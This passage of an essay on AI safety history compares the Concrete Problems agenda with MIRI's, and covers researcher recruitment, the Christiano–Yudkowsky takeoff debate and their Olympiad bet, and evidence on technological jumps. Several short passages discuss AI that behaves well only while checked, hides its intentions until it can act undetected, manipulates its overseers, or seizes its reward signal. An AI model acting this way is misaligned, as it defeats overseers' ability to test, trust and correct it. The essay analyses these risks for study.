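MIRI's researchers were working on several of the same problems. The Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk on MIRI's second agenda, lists actions that are hard to evaluate, a problem similar to scalable oversight, and edge cases that still satisfy the goal, a problem similar to reward hacking. The second agenda also had a section on measuring impact. Both groups cited Bird and Layzell's experiment, which accidentally produced a radio. Soares and Fallenstein took it as a reason to have theory before testing, while Amodei and colleagues took it as an early case of reward hacking that called for more experiments.

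The agendas differed more over what counted as a solution. *Concrete Problems* proposes adversarial blinding, which uses training to stop an agent from understanding how its reward works, so that the agent can't easily cheat. Blinding fails the long-term standard of Taylor and colleagues because it relies on the system's ignorance. It can still be useful to someone who expects gradual progress, because it protects the current generation of systems and researchers can replace it when it starts to fail. If the next system might be vastly more capable, researchers may have no chance to replace it.

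None of the five problems is about an AI that conceals its aims. A robot that sweeps dirt under a rug deceives its owner, but anyone who lifts the rug will find out, whereas an AI that behaves well only because it knows someone is checking would pass the inspection. Amodei had considered manipulation in 2013, when he suggested limiting how many rounds of feedback an AI could have with people before they significantly changed its design. Yudkowsky objected to a related idea, wiping the AI's memory between steps, arguing that whatever made it manipulate people the first time would make it do so again.

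The omission follows from how Amodei and colleagues chose their problems. No AI system in 2016 could plausibly hide its goals from its developers, so there was nothing to observe and no obvious experiment to run. Favouring problems visible in current systems tends to leave out failures that appear only in much stronger ones, however serious. Karnofsky, who had wanted a laboratory for experimenting on AI, later discussed this limit of testing in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022). An AI that passes its tests may be safe, or it may be good at hiding what it does. He called this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who doped for years without failing enough tests to be caught.

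## Gradual progress as an argument for recruiting researchers

Another of Steinhardt's reasons for starting with ordinary systems was that other researchers would listen. On 21 January 2014, less than three months after the meeting with Karnofsky, he talked with Muehlhauser about how MIRI could win over academics. MIRI published a six-page transcript, which it had again edited and paraphrased.

### What Steinhardt told MIRI to say

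According to MIRI's transcript, Muehlhauser thought his main obstacle was that AI researchers had never studied the arguments about the long-term future. He would meet someone who put advanced AI 300 years away and had no particular reason for the number. Steinhardt thought culture and communication were bigger obstacles. He would argue that badly engineered systems do harm, that people rely more and more on autonomous systems, and that somebody therefore has to work out how to avoid unacceptable errors. A listener can accept this argument without having any opinion on superintelligence. Steinhardt said he didn't share all of MIRI's views on self-improving AI but still thought the problem was really important.

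He also recommended thinking in terms of a "sliding scale" of complexity, from existing systems to those of a few decades later. He said that turning a very hard problem into a series of increasingly difficult ones gives you a much better way to make progress. This advice about method would also suit a mathematician, but applying it to AI depends on a forecast that people will have time to study the intermediate systems.

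Steinhardt saw a weakness in his proposal, because the work that helps with the easier problems may be entirely different from the work that helps with the harder ones. Muehlhauser expected this to be common. He thought making a self-improving AI safe was a different kind of problem from making a self-driving car safe, because the AI would be too capable for people to test it, turn it off, tweak it and test it again.

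Muehlhauser had already drafted a similar pitch under the name "trustworthy autonomous programs". He said some people disliked it because they expected it to lead researchers "to work on things that are barely valuable at all". He still thought the approach worthwhile, but what he had seen at MIRI's workshops supports their worry. People's reasons for working on a problem affected which part of it they chose. Participants who treated a puzzle as interesting logic, and didn't ask how an AI would use the answer, could work all day on questions very close to MIRI's and produce nothing of value to it.

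Steinhardt was mostly giving his real opinion rather than suggesting a sales technique. He said he didn't know how to convince AI researchers that decision theory was relevant, "because I don't think it's likely to be relevant". He was advising MIRI to leave out claims he doubted, but MIRI believed those claims, so for MIRI the same pitch would have been more of a tactic. Muehlhauser saw that the pitch might not get anyone to work on what Yudkowsky considered useful. It could still attract people to program synthesis, in which software writes other software to meet a specification, and Muehlhauser suspected that this might be more useful than decision theory.

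### How *Concrete Problems* addressed its readers

*Concrete Problems* follows Steinhardt's advice closely. Amodei and colleagues wrote that it is usually most productive "to frame accident risk" in terms of practical issues with modern techniques, and that extreme scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They cited Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, two critics of Bostrom's book, for this complaint, so sceptical readers would have found familiar objections in the introduction. They listed MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community". They also warned that small accidents could cause a justified loss of trust in automated systems, a concern that any engineer could share.

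However, the problems had changed since 2014. When Muehlhauser asked what researchers should work on, Steinhardt first suggested turning intuitively desirable constraints into formal specifications, then making verification more flexible. Two and a half years later, he and his co-authors wrote that formal verification was often not feasible for modern machine learning, and proposed experiments.

The announcements were even more reassuring. Olah, writing for Google, began with the belief that AI would be overwhelmingly useful, and called it essential to ground concerns in real machine-learning research. OpenAI acknowledged that many researchers had wondered how much safety research was possible yet. It pointed out that some of the problems were already in OpenAI Gym, its toolkit for testing learning agents, and said it hoped the paper would "inspire more people to work on AI safety research".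 Neither announcement mentioned superintelligence or how fast AI might improve. The Future of Life Institute had readers who already worried about the long term. Krakovna (2016) told them in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* that the problems were relevant to both near-term and long-term safety.

A year later, Amodei described his motives in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin, 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*). He said the machine-learning community had been a little confused about AI safety. Many people in it thought the subject was about machines malevolently attacking their creators, and others worried that any talk of safety would feed that fear. He was also unhappy with the safety community, which discussed AGI so abstractly that he couldn't see what anyone should do. The paper's "explicit strategy" was to identify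 problems that occur in both weak and powerful systems, work on the weak version, and update the techniques as systems improve. He wanted researchers' work to lead towards AGI without their having to mention it constantly.

Amodei was much less definite about pace. He preferred the term AGI to superintelligence because "no one knows whether a machine will rocket past human level or not". Asked how much AGI would speed up science and technology, he guessed, with huge uncertainty, that things could probably happen pretty fast. He firmly believed in "a magic of empiricism", because long chains of reasoning easily lose touch with reality. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, Kaufman reports him saying that the work matters more the sooner AGI arrives, because researchers would have less time to learn how to specify complex goals. So the framing was sincere as well as persuasive, but it reflected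 a belief about how research succeeds and is poor evidence that Amodei expected a slow takeoff.

### Recruitment as a goal in itself

Open Philanthropy was more explicit about recruitment. Earlier in 2016 Karnofsky, who now ran the organisation, explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why it would make AI a priority. Work on technical problems might reduce risks directly, and it might also build the community of people who would deal with later risks. He thought that community would be hard to build "in the absence of concrete technical challenges". Helping a field grow could be worth the money even if the projects themselves proved useless. On this view, a research problem can be valuable because it attracts good people, whether or not its solution applies to dangerous AI. Karnofsky added, however, that the recruits should be doing plausibly useful work.

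He didn't assume gradual progress either. He warned that a few conceptual breakthroughs could make AI improve rapidly and unexpectedly, leaving society less able to prepare. He also described a learning system that appears safe in tests but then seizes control of its own reward signal in a higher-stakes setting.

When Amodei and colleagues published their paper, Karnofsky recommended it to anyone who wanted a sense of how tractable the risks were, and said it described the sort of research he would be most excited to fund. He disclosed that four of the authors were friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy. Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano were also the advisors who reviewed MIRI's papers when Open Philanthropy considered giving it a grant that year.

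Open Philanthropy chose to grant MIRI $500,000 rather than a larger option of $1.5 million a year for two years. Its advisors agreed that the Agent Foundations work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about such topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about this work. Open Philanthropy also objected to MIRI's manner, which it believed had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment, or reluctant to work on the risks for fear of being associated with MIRI. This is a funder's impression, unsupported by figures, but it helps explain why people who wanted to recruit researchers would avoid MIRI's framing, whatever they thought about takeoff.

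### Whether the framing works

In the 2016 interview that Conn published, Amodei said the response to the paper had been even better than he expected. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and outspoken critic of long-term worries, had told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought doubts like Etzioni's came largely from vagueness about what anyone could work on. Since he joined OpenAI, a number of people had also told him they wanted to work on safety.

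This is an author's account of how his own paper was received, and Etzioni could have approved of the paper without changing his mind. The audience may also have been friendlier than people supposed. Before the paper appeared, Karnofsky's team asked to speak with 35 researchers, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and spoke with 25 of them. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, though a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk.

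In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, studied the question more systematically by interviewing 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Among all 97, 76% had heard of AI safety and 41% of AI alignment. Of the 55 who said whether they would like to work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. That share probably overstates the interest, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had already rejected the arguments. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or to have a specific research question or some incentive. Some of those who weren't interested said they would first need to see examples of the risk in current systems. Both responses support Steinhardt's advice.

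The interviews also point to a risk in recruiting with the incremental premise. Common reasons for rejecting the alignment argument included that people would solve such problems in the normal course of AI development, and that they would test systems and catch the faults before release. Researchers who think gradual progress leaves plenty of time to fix things may decide to let somebody else fix them later. Recruiters therefore have to convince researchers that the problems are small enough to study now and that they won't go away by themselves.

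Gates didn't use that pitch, however. The interviews dealt directly with highly intelligent systems, such as an AI chief executive told to maximise profit, and with the argument that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Five or six months later, 51% of participants reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work as a result. Talking frankly about advanced AI can apparently influence researchers too, at least those willing to have a long conversation about it, though there was no comparison group who heard about cleaning robots instead.

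For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Burns had about 28 researchers rate eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated Steinhardt's series of posts *More Is Different for AI* highest, followed by a talk by Gates. A talk by Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last, just below an essay by Ajeya Cotra, though both are popular among effective altruists. The researchers repeatedly complained about philosophical approaches, speculation, and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. They wanted empirical evidence and to hear from AI researchers. *Concrete Problems* closely fits these preferences.

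But the researchers in the study by Gates and Burns had rated how much they liked each piece, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. Readers pointed out in the LessWrong discussion that these ratings don't measure whether anyone came to take the risks more seriously. An article that wasn't about AI risk could have received the highest ratings. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment, and one reader guessed that a typical researcher would finish them and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that the field existed. Another suspected that the author's standing affected the ratings, and wanted to repeat the test with the names swapped. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of arguing for gradual progress. Steinhardt's title refers to the idea that a large enough difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind, which doesn't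 imply smooth progress.

Support for safety research has grown. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues have repeatedly asked authors at leading machine-learning conferences whether society should give it more priority. About half said yes in 2016 (352 respondents), 69% in 2022 (738) and 70% in 2023 (2,778). Nearly all of the rise came in the six years after *Concrete Problems*, so the paper could have contributed. But those years also brought programs that write fluent text, new money for safety research and a much larger field, any of which could also have raised the figure. The surveys drew different respondents each time, and their results can't be used to trace anyone's opinion to a particular paper. They also define safety research so broadly that someone who just wants models to be easier to interpret can count as a supporter.

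### What recruits choose to work on

If the framing does attract researchers, it also influences which problems the field studies. Amodei told Kaufman that there were many more promising directions than researchers, so what people explored depended heavily on what interested them. Steinhardt had said in 2014 that people tend to work on what they can evaluate. A pitch that offers measurable progress on existing machines will attract researchers who enjoy that kind of work. They will probably choose more problems like it, and then train students and review papers, so the field could go on neglecting failures such as machines concealing their aims.

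Amodei accepted much of this. He told Wiblin that some dangers were almost certainly specific to powerful systems, but he was much less confident that anyone could identify them in advance, so he preferred to start with the problems people could identify. Some of his colleagues thought his safety research was ordinary machine learning with no clear connection to AGI. He said he would be "pretty happy" even if they turned out to be right, since that would mean nobody could have worked on safety until later. That doesn't follow, because his experiments might prove irrelevant even though other work, harder to test or publish, would have helped.

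One participant in the LessWrong discussion was alarmed by the idea of choosing arguments because they convince people, whether or not they are true. Another replied that it is fair to begin with points the listener already accepts, provided that everything you say is true, and that he would be happy for sceptics to do the same with him. *Concrete Problems* seems to meet that standard, judging by what Amodei and Steinhardt said elsewhere. But an honest pitch can still draw a whole field towards the problems that are easiest to demonstrate.

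A field that recruits this way probably needs to support some people who don't fit it. Open Philanthropy said it funded MIRI despite its doubts partly because it thought some researchers should concentrate on how standard approaches could go wrong. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) records a renewal of $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, when MIRI's annual budget had been about $2 million.

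## The view that progress is continuous and still very fast

Paul Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and was the most optimistic of Open Philanthropy's advisors about MIRI's theory. His 2018 forecast in "Takeoff speeds" doesn't fit either premise well. He expected AI to improve without a jump, so that weaker systems would transform the world before a very powerful one existed. But he thought the very powerful system would probably follow a few years later, and that people could easily waste those years unless they prepared beforehand.

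### The doubling test

Christiano expressed "slow takeoff" as a prediction that world economic output will double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year; at 3% a year, it takes 23 years. The four-year period has to end before the one-year doubling starts, because otherwise any one-year doubling would meet the condition by counting as the last year of a four-year doubling. Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

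The test measures speed rather than continuity. If world output grows by 10%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 60% and 100% in successive years, it multiplies by 2.2 in the first four years, so the takeoff counts as slow, even though annual growth rises from 10% to 100% within six years. If growth is instead 3%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 100%, output multiplies by only 1.5 in the four years before the one-year doubling. That takeoff counts as fast, even though growth rose steadily and involved no sudden discovery.

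Christiano argued that people who disagree about takeoff mostly disagree about the years before superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives in 2040, the world of 2038 may look fairly ordinary after a fast takeoff begins late, apart from some impressive software, whereas in a slow takeoff AI has already transformed the economy by then. A slow takeoff therefore means that AI has a larger impact sooner. In a September 2021 conversation with Christiano that MIRI published, Yudkowsky called this framing "disingenuous". He said that the date of superintelligence isn't fixed and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect it later, so the large effects may also come later. Christiano's claim is correct if the date stays the same, but it doesn't mean that someone who expects a slow takeoff should expect dramatic changes sooner from today.

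### Why a worse version should come first

Christiano argued that a worse version of something is usually easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would change the world almost as much, so investors have a reason to pay for the worse version. If a project can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth spending half as much on an AI that could merely transform it, and collecting the profits in the meantime. Christiano named nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to this pattern.

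Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. If the final system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier system could have done so in a month, and the explosion would have started with the earlier system. When AI's contribution to research overtakes the human contribution, the two are about equal, so he expected AI to be doubling its impact in roughly a year at that point. He asked Yudkowsky why AI would overtake people only once it could double its impact in ten seconds.

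Each doubling then takes less time than the last. Christiano imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, then doubling it again after six months, and again after another three. If the doublings take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, the whole series takes two years. As in Bostrom's model, progress follows a smooth curve that starts slowly and becomes almost instantaneous by the end.

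Christiano thought the comparison between chimpanzees and humans was the best argument against his view. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, so usefulness could jump as a by-product of selection for something else. He expected companies to select AI for usefulness from the start, which should make its usefulness rise more steadily. Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution selected humans for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, yet produced an animal that can build a nuclear plant. He concluded that a small change in design can make intelligence far more general, whatever the designer was aiming for. Christiano's reply makes the chimpanzee a poor guide to what companies will build. But companies can only sell designs that exist, and his reply doesn't show that useful designs exist at every level of ability.

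### Thresholds and red tape

Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful AI would have precursors, but he doubted that their effects would be proportionate. An hour before Fermi's reactor became critical, it was an almost critical pile of bricks that produced hardly any power. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. In another of his examples, an AI that could hide 95% of what its actions meant would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect people to catch it, whereas one that could hide everything would act. A slight improvement in its ability to hide would therefore change its behaviour completely.

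He also rejected world output as a measure. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. He argued that regulation and inertia keep the economy on its trend, and that a new technology has to get past them before it shows up in the statistics. People could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would hardly get it to patients any sooner. The company that ended the world might also have the technology for a true self-driving car, which regulators would have approved a few years later.

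Christiano answered that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips, and that the whole world was unlikely to refuse to build them. He expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars, which would make it hard for a small project to leap ahead. But he conceded that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. So a change in law or company policy could make takeoff abrupt even if AI's abilities rose smoothly.

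The doubling test has a related weakness. By December 2026 the world economy had not doubled over four years. If output grows by 3% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37% in each of the next two years to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2028. Anyone who expects superintelligence to start doubling the economy every year from 2029 therefore almost certainly expects a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even if every measure of AI ability stays on trend until then. In 2021 Yudkowsky asked what would follow if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said his prediction would have been wrong if that meant an AI building a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures most of a star's energy), as opposed to things merely feeling crazy.

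### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on. Christiano expected the income from coding assistants to start small and roughly double every year, but Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised by five years of stagnation or by a massive leap within two years. Christiano also offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045, but noted in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

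In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky found that they disagreed about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students with six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. Christiano recorded their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. He didn't plan to change his own again, but he gave Yudkowsky a few more weeks to revise his.

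| An AI built before the contest, in any year from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins gold within the time limits | 8% | More than 16% | Yes, in 2025 |
| Solves the hardest problem | 4% | No forecast | No |

The hardest problem was usually the sixth, with exceptions for some subjects that machines might find easier. Yudkowsky's figure originally referred to the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, a slightly looser condition. Christiano later treated the figure as exactly 16%.

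Before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote detailed terms in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language, but only complete solutions would count. It had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours, and its developers couldn't adjust it after seeing the questions. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

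In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold threshold for the first time (Reuters, *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition*, 2025). Google DeepMind's system scored 35 points out of 42, which the Olympiad's president confirmed (Dawn, 2025). OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model, which it said had followed the human contestants' rules and had no tools or internet access (quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*). Both systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Christiano confirmed that the forecast had come true, and a later copy of the market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, shows that the market resolved on 9 December.

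Yudkowsky won, but the result favours him only by a factor of two, because he had given an AI gold twice the probability that Christiano did. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. But Yudkowsky, at 16%, also thought gold was unlikely. One participant in the discussion believed that most people working in deep learning would have gone higher than 16%. If so, the result supports ordinary optimism about deep learning at least as much as it supports Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence. Christiano said this possibility made him uneasy about the bet, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to have the more contrarian position.

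In 2022 Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That update is right only if gold is about 2.3 times as likely when a hard takeoff is coming as when it isn't. He thought gold would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit progress more than gradual scaling does. But he warned in the same post that the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because investment in theorem proving had been low. It also couldn't test trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

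The warning seems sounder than the proposed update. Christiano always expected faster gains in areas where people had spent little, and a contest that becomes a showcase for the largest AI companies is a good example. Telling a sudden jump from steady improvement also requires scores from the years before and after, not just a yes-or-no result.

Those scores look fairly gradual. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems then took up to three days on some of them, according to the company's account, which Simon Willison quotes. In 2025 a single Google model solved five within the time limit, without the translation. In 2026 two Chinese companies announced perfect scores, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. That is one more problem each year,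 but the series is very short, and it understates the progress between 2024 and 2025 because the conditions became much stricter.

The difficulty of the problems also varies from year to year. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 25 is medium and 50 is "brutal". The five problems the AI systems solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Another Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from a similar American contest, and one of the 2024 systems had solved a problem rated 40. Epoch AI concluded that the gold medals mainly showed an improvement in reliability, since each system submitted a single set of proofs with no logical gaps. The failures on the sixth problem ruled out only extremely rapid progress. With a more typical range of problems, the results might have shown much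 more about whether AI had gained a new ability.

Christiano's error was mostly about speed. In his 2025 comment on the prediction market, he wrote that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had thought the most likely route to gold was a more traditional theorem prover in an easy year, and that a language model was very unlikely to be able to solve hard, one-off combinatorics problems. Language models won gold, which he did not expect, but the problem they failed to solve was a hard combinatorics problem.

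### Useful lessons and little time to apply them

If Christiano is right, experiments on current systems are worth doing, because a dangerous AI will have predecessors that could do nearly the same things. Researchers can find out which faults persist from one system to the next and which remedies stop working. But they can't count on having decades to do it, and even if progress is continuous, there may still be a first critical try, when a failure could not be corrected afterwards.

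Tom Davidson's forecast also assumes continuous progress, but it allows for a very short transition from early to full automation. His central estimate is three years, within a wide range. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gives a 25% chance that the transition will take less than one year and about a 10% chance that it will take less than three months, though he considers the last figure especially uncertain. Astral Codex Ten reports that he thinks "slow takeoff" is a misnomer.

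Suppose again that a laboratory needs six months to correct a flaw. If AI's impact takes 12 months to double, then 6, then 3, the laboratory can correct two flaws during the first doubling, one during the second, and none during the third. But if AI speeds up safety research as much as everything else, the laboratory can correct two flaws during every doubling. Whether it can keep up therefore depends largely on how much of the safety work AI can do, and on whether people can trust the results without months of checking.

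Some work will remain slow whatever AI can do, such as observing a system's behavior over a long period or getting governments to agree on rules. People who expect continuous but fast progress have good reason to start this work early, and to start early on theory too if it takes decades to develop and AI can't safely be left to produce it. Yudkowsky doubted that warnings from weaker systems would help much with governments. He predicted, according to MIRI's index of the conversations, that governments would not prepare for AI's effects or coordinate around them. His example was Covid, when rich countries let regulators keep to their usual pace and didn't rush to build more vaccine factories.

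Fast progress also changes which safety methods are worth having. If researchers expect to replace their method at every doubling, they have a year to find the next one during the first doubling but only six weeks during the fourth.

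## Evidence on jumps in progress available in 2014–2016

Christiano and Yudkowsky both argued from historical examples, but anyone can find a few examples for either side. It is more informative to measure how smoothly each of many technologies improved. Some of this work already existed when the agendas came out, and MIRI had published part of it.

### How algorithms improve

Katja Grace compiled records of progress in several areas of computing while she was a visiting researcher at MIRI, which wanted the data for its work on the intelligence explosion. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) suggested that if algorithms reliably became twice as good every six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long.

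| Area | Measure | Typical progress |
|---|---|---|
| Logic problems (SAT) | Time to find values that make a formula true | 5–15% better a year |
| Chess | Elo rating | 50 points a year over four decades |
| Go | Handicap stones | One stone a year over three decades |
| Factoring | Digits in the largest number factored | 5.5 digits a year over two decades |
| Physics simulations | Effective computing speed | Exponential growth |
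| Operations research, such as production planning | Speed on one class of problems | Doubled every year |
| Machine learning | Percentage accuracy | Steeply diminishing gains |

To separate software gains from hardware gains, Grace looked for tests that ran old and new programs on the same machine. Where she found none, she estimated the gain from faster hardware and subtracted it. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, or a third to a half of the total. An AI that could rewrite software but not build chip factories could therefore still affect a substantial share of progress.

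A later test in chess suggests the same thing. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes running a strong modern chess program at the speed of an ordinary 1997 computer. The program's rating was about 3,000, higher than any human's, whereas IBM had needed a supercomputer to beat Garry Kasparov that year. Chess therefore had a computing overhang. Spare hardware causes a jump only if the missing software arrives all at once, but programmers found the better chess algorithms a little at a time, so ratings rose steadily.

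Grace concluded that improvements tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve on the scale of years. Some of the smoothness comes from averaging, because individual measures could jump or stall. One logic problem took about 1,800 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. In a series of Go matches against young human players, the handicap that programs needed to win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in a single year, and in another period didn't change for three years. Grace also warned that people tend to report on problems where progress has been fast, and that easily measured abilities may improve faster than others.

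### Six thousand years in one step

AI Impacts then looked at jumps in technology in general. It published the first version of *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) on 31 December, eight days after MIRI released its agenda. Grace, who now worked there, announced a list of such jumps the following week. Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, explained why the question of whether AI will progress gradually or abruptly should come early. People can forecast gradual progress from benchmark scores or from the rate at which machines replace workers, but these indicators are much less useful if progress is abrupt.

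By the time of AI Impacts (2019), the researchers had collected about ninety suggestions of technologies in which progress might have jumped. For each one they investigated, they looked for a measure with a historical record, calculated the size of any discontinuity, and judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to call the discontinuity "robust". Because they looked for jumps, their results give at best a loose upper limit on how common jumps are.

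Nuclear weapons were the most extreme early case. Over about 1,100 years, the energy in a given weight of explosive had doubled less than twice. The first nuclear weapons then multiplied it by more than two thousand, or eleven doublings. At the earlier rate of nearly 600 years per doubling, that jump equals more than 6,000 years of progress. AI Impacts later put the figure at about 7,000 years. If the earlier trend is treated as linear rather than exponential, the figure is about three million years.

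Energy per dollar, by contrast, shows no sign of a jump. AI Impacts estimated that an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars and excluding development costs. A ton of TNT cost about $10,500, though that price leaves out a casing and fuse and so slightly understates the cost of a conventional bomb. Energy per kilogram is the better measure for someone deciding whether one aircraft can destroy a city. But a theory that investors smooth out progress, like Christiano's, makes a stronger prediction about energy per dollar.

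*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) argued that this jump is separate from Yudkowsky's example of Fermi's reactor, which he used to illustrate self-improvement. Yudkowsky's example concerns how quickly a single pile of uranium goes from inert to highly reactive. Weapons improved so abruptly because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between. Chain reactions don't explain the jump, since chemical explosives use them too. Grace saw no obvious equivalent of that energy gap in AI, so the history of the bomb is poor evidence for an abrupt takeoff even if Yudkowsky's analogy is sound.

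Another early case was superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Grace first estimated that they jumped ahead in 1986 by about 150 years of progress at the previous rate. The finished study found a 26-year jump in 1986, from a new class of materials, and a 140-year jump in 1987, from a better material of the same class. The first jump therefore gave about a year's warning of the much larger second one.

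### Chess, photographs and video games

The ratings of chess programs rose steadily, apart from the 2008 jump, which equaled four years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman play.

Progress in image recognition looked more dramatic. In the annual ImageNet contest, programs label photographs, and until 2012 every entry got at least a quarter of them wrong. That October AlexNet, a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group, got 16.4% wrong. Grace's 2013 report quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of this type of network, who wrote that the whole field was stunned. He added that the method was his own "good old convolutional net" with a few tricks, run very efficiently on graphics processors. The report also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis,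 who had the impression that vision and language software usually levels off well below human ability. He granted that startling improvements sometimes occur, such as Hinton's recent success.

The best error rate fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, from 28.2% to 25.8%. It fell by another 9.4 points in 2012, which would have taken nearly four years at the earlier rate, so the 2012 result was about three years ahead of the trend. But lowering an error rate from 50% to 49% is surely easier than lowering it from 2% to 1%, and a measure that allows for this makes the jump larger. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives a jump of four years using the logarithm of the error rate and six using its reciprocal. All three figures depend on a very short trend, a single year of earlier change.

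Atari games had even less history. DeepMind published its game-playing system in December 2013, when the standard set of test games was barely a year old. Researchers score a program on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional human tester is 100%. If random play earns 100 points and the tester earns 1,100, a program that earns 2,100 scores 200%. Sarah Constantin's *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) reproduces a graph on which these scores seem to grow exponentially, and notes that the same progress could be a straight line on a logarithmic scale like Elo. Neither scale shows that one learning method worked on many different games, which was the most striking thing about the system.

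### AlphaGo

Go programs were improving by one handicap stone a year. A handicap stone is an extra move that the weaker player gets at the start. In March 2013 the program Crazy Stone beat a former top professional after receiving four handicap stones, so someone extending the trend might have expected an even game with a professional in about 2017.

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015. It used one neural network to suggest good moves and another to judge who was winning, and both guided a search through possible continuations. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. DeepMind wrote that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. Compared with the record of handicap games rather than with people's expectations, the win over Fan Hui came perhaps two years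 early. The win over Lee, a much stronger player, was further ahead of that record, and the last few handicap stones might have taken longer to eliminate than the earlier ones.

A large part of the gain came from hardware. In DeepMind's tests, Crazy Stone had an Elo rating of about 1,900. AlphaGo scored about 2,200 with one graphics processor, 2,900 with eight, and a little over 3,100 with 176. Most of its lead over the older program disappeared when it ran on a single graphics processor. The older programs would not necessarily have caught up on DeepMind's machines, because in Grace's data each doubling of computing power added fewer points than the last. These figures also leave out the computing power needed to train AlphaGo's networks, which was large.

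DeepMind also put far more effort into AlphaGo than had gone into earlier Go programs. Grace had found in 2013 that individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most Go programs, whereas AlphaGo had more than a dozen leading researchers and Google's money. Spending was rising across the field. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that the computing power behind the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between those two systems, or about tenfold a year, mainly because researchers found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. A sudden increase in spending can produce a real jump in ability, but such increases can't be repeated indefinitely, and people may anticipate them.

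*Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes a passage in which AI Impacts called Go a "particularly important" case to check, with an adjustment for hardware. But AI Impacts' finished case studies leave out Go, the AI result people most often cite as a jump, so there is no agreed estimate of the size of any jump.

### Opposite lessons from the same games

Yudkowsky thought the Go results supported his side of his debate with Robin Hanson. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), he wrote that AlphaGo's games against Lee could seem evenly matched to human players although AlphaGo went on to win. He then added a note that its loss in the fourth game had partly invalidated what he wrote.

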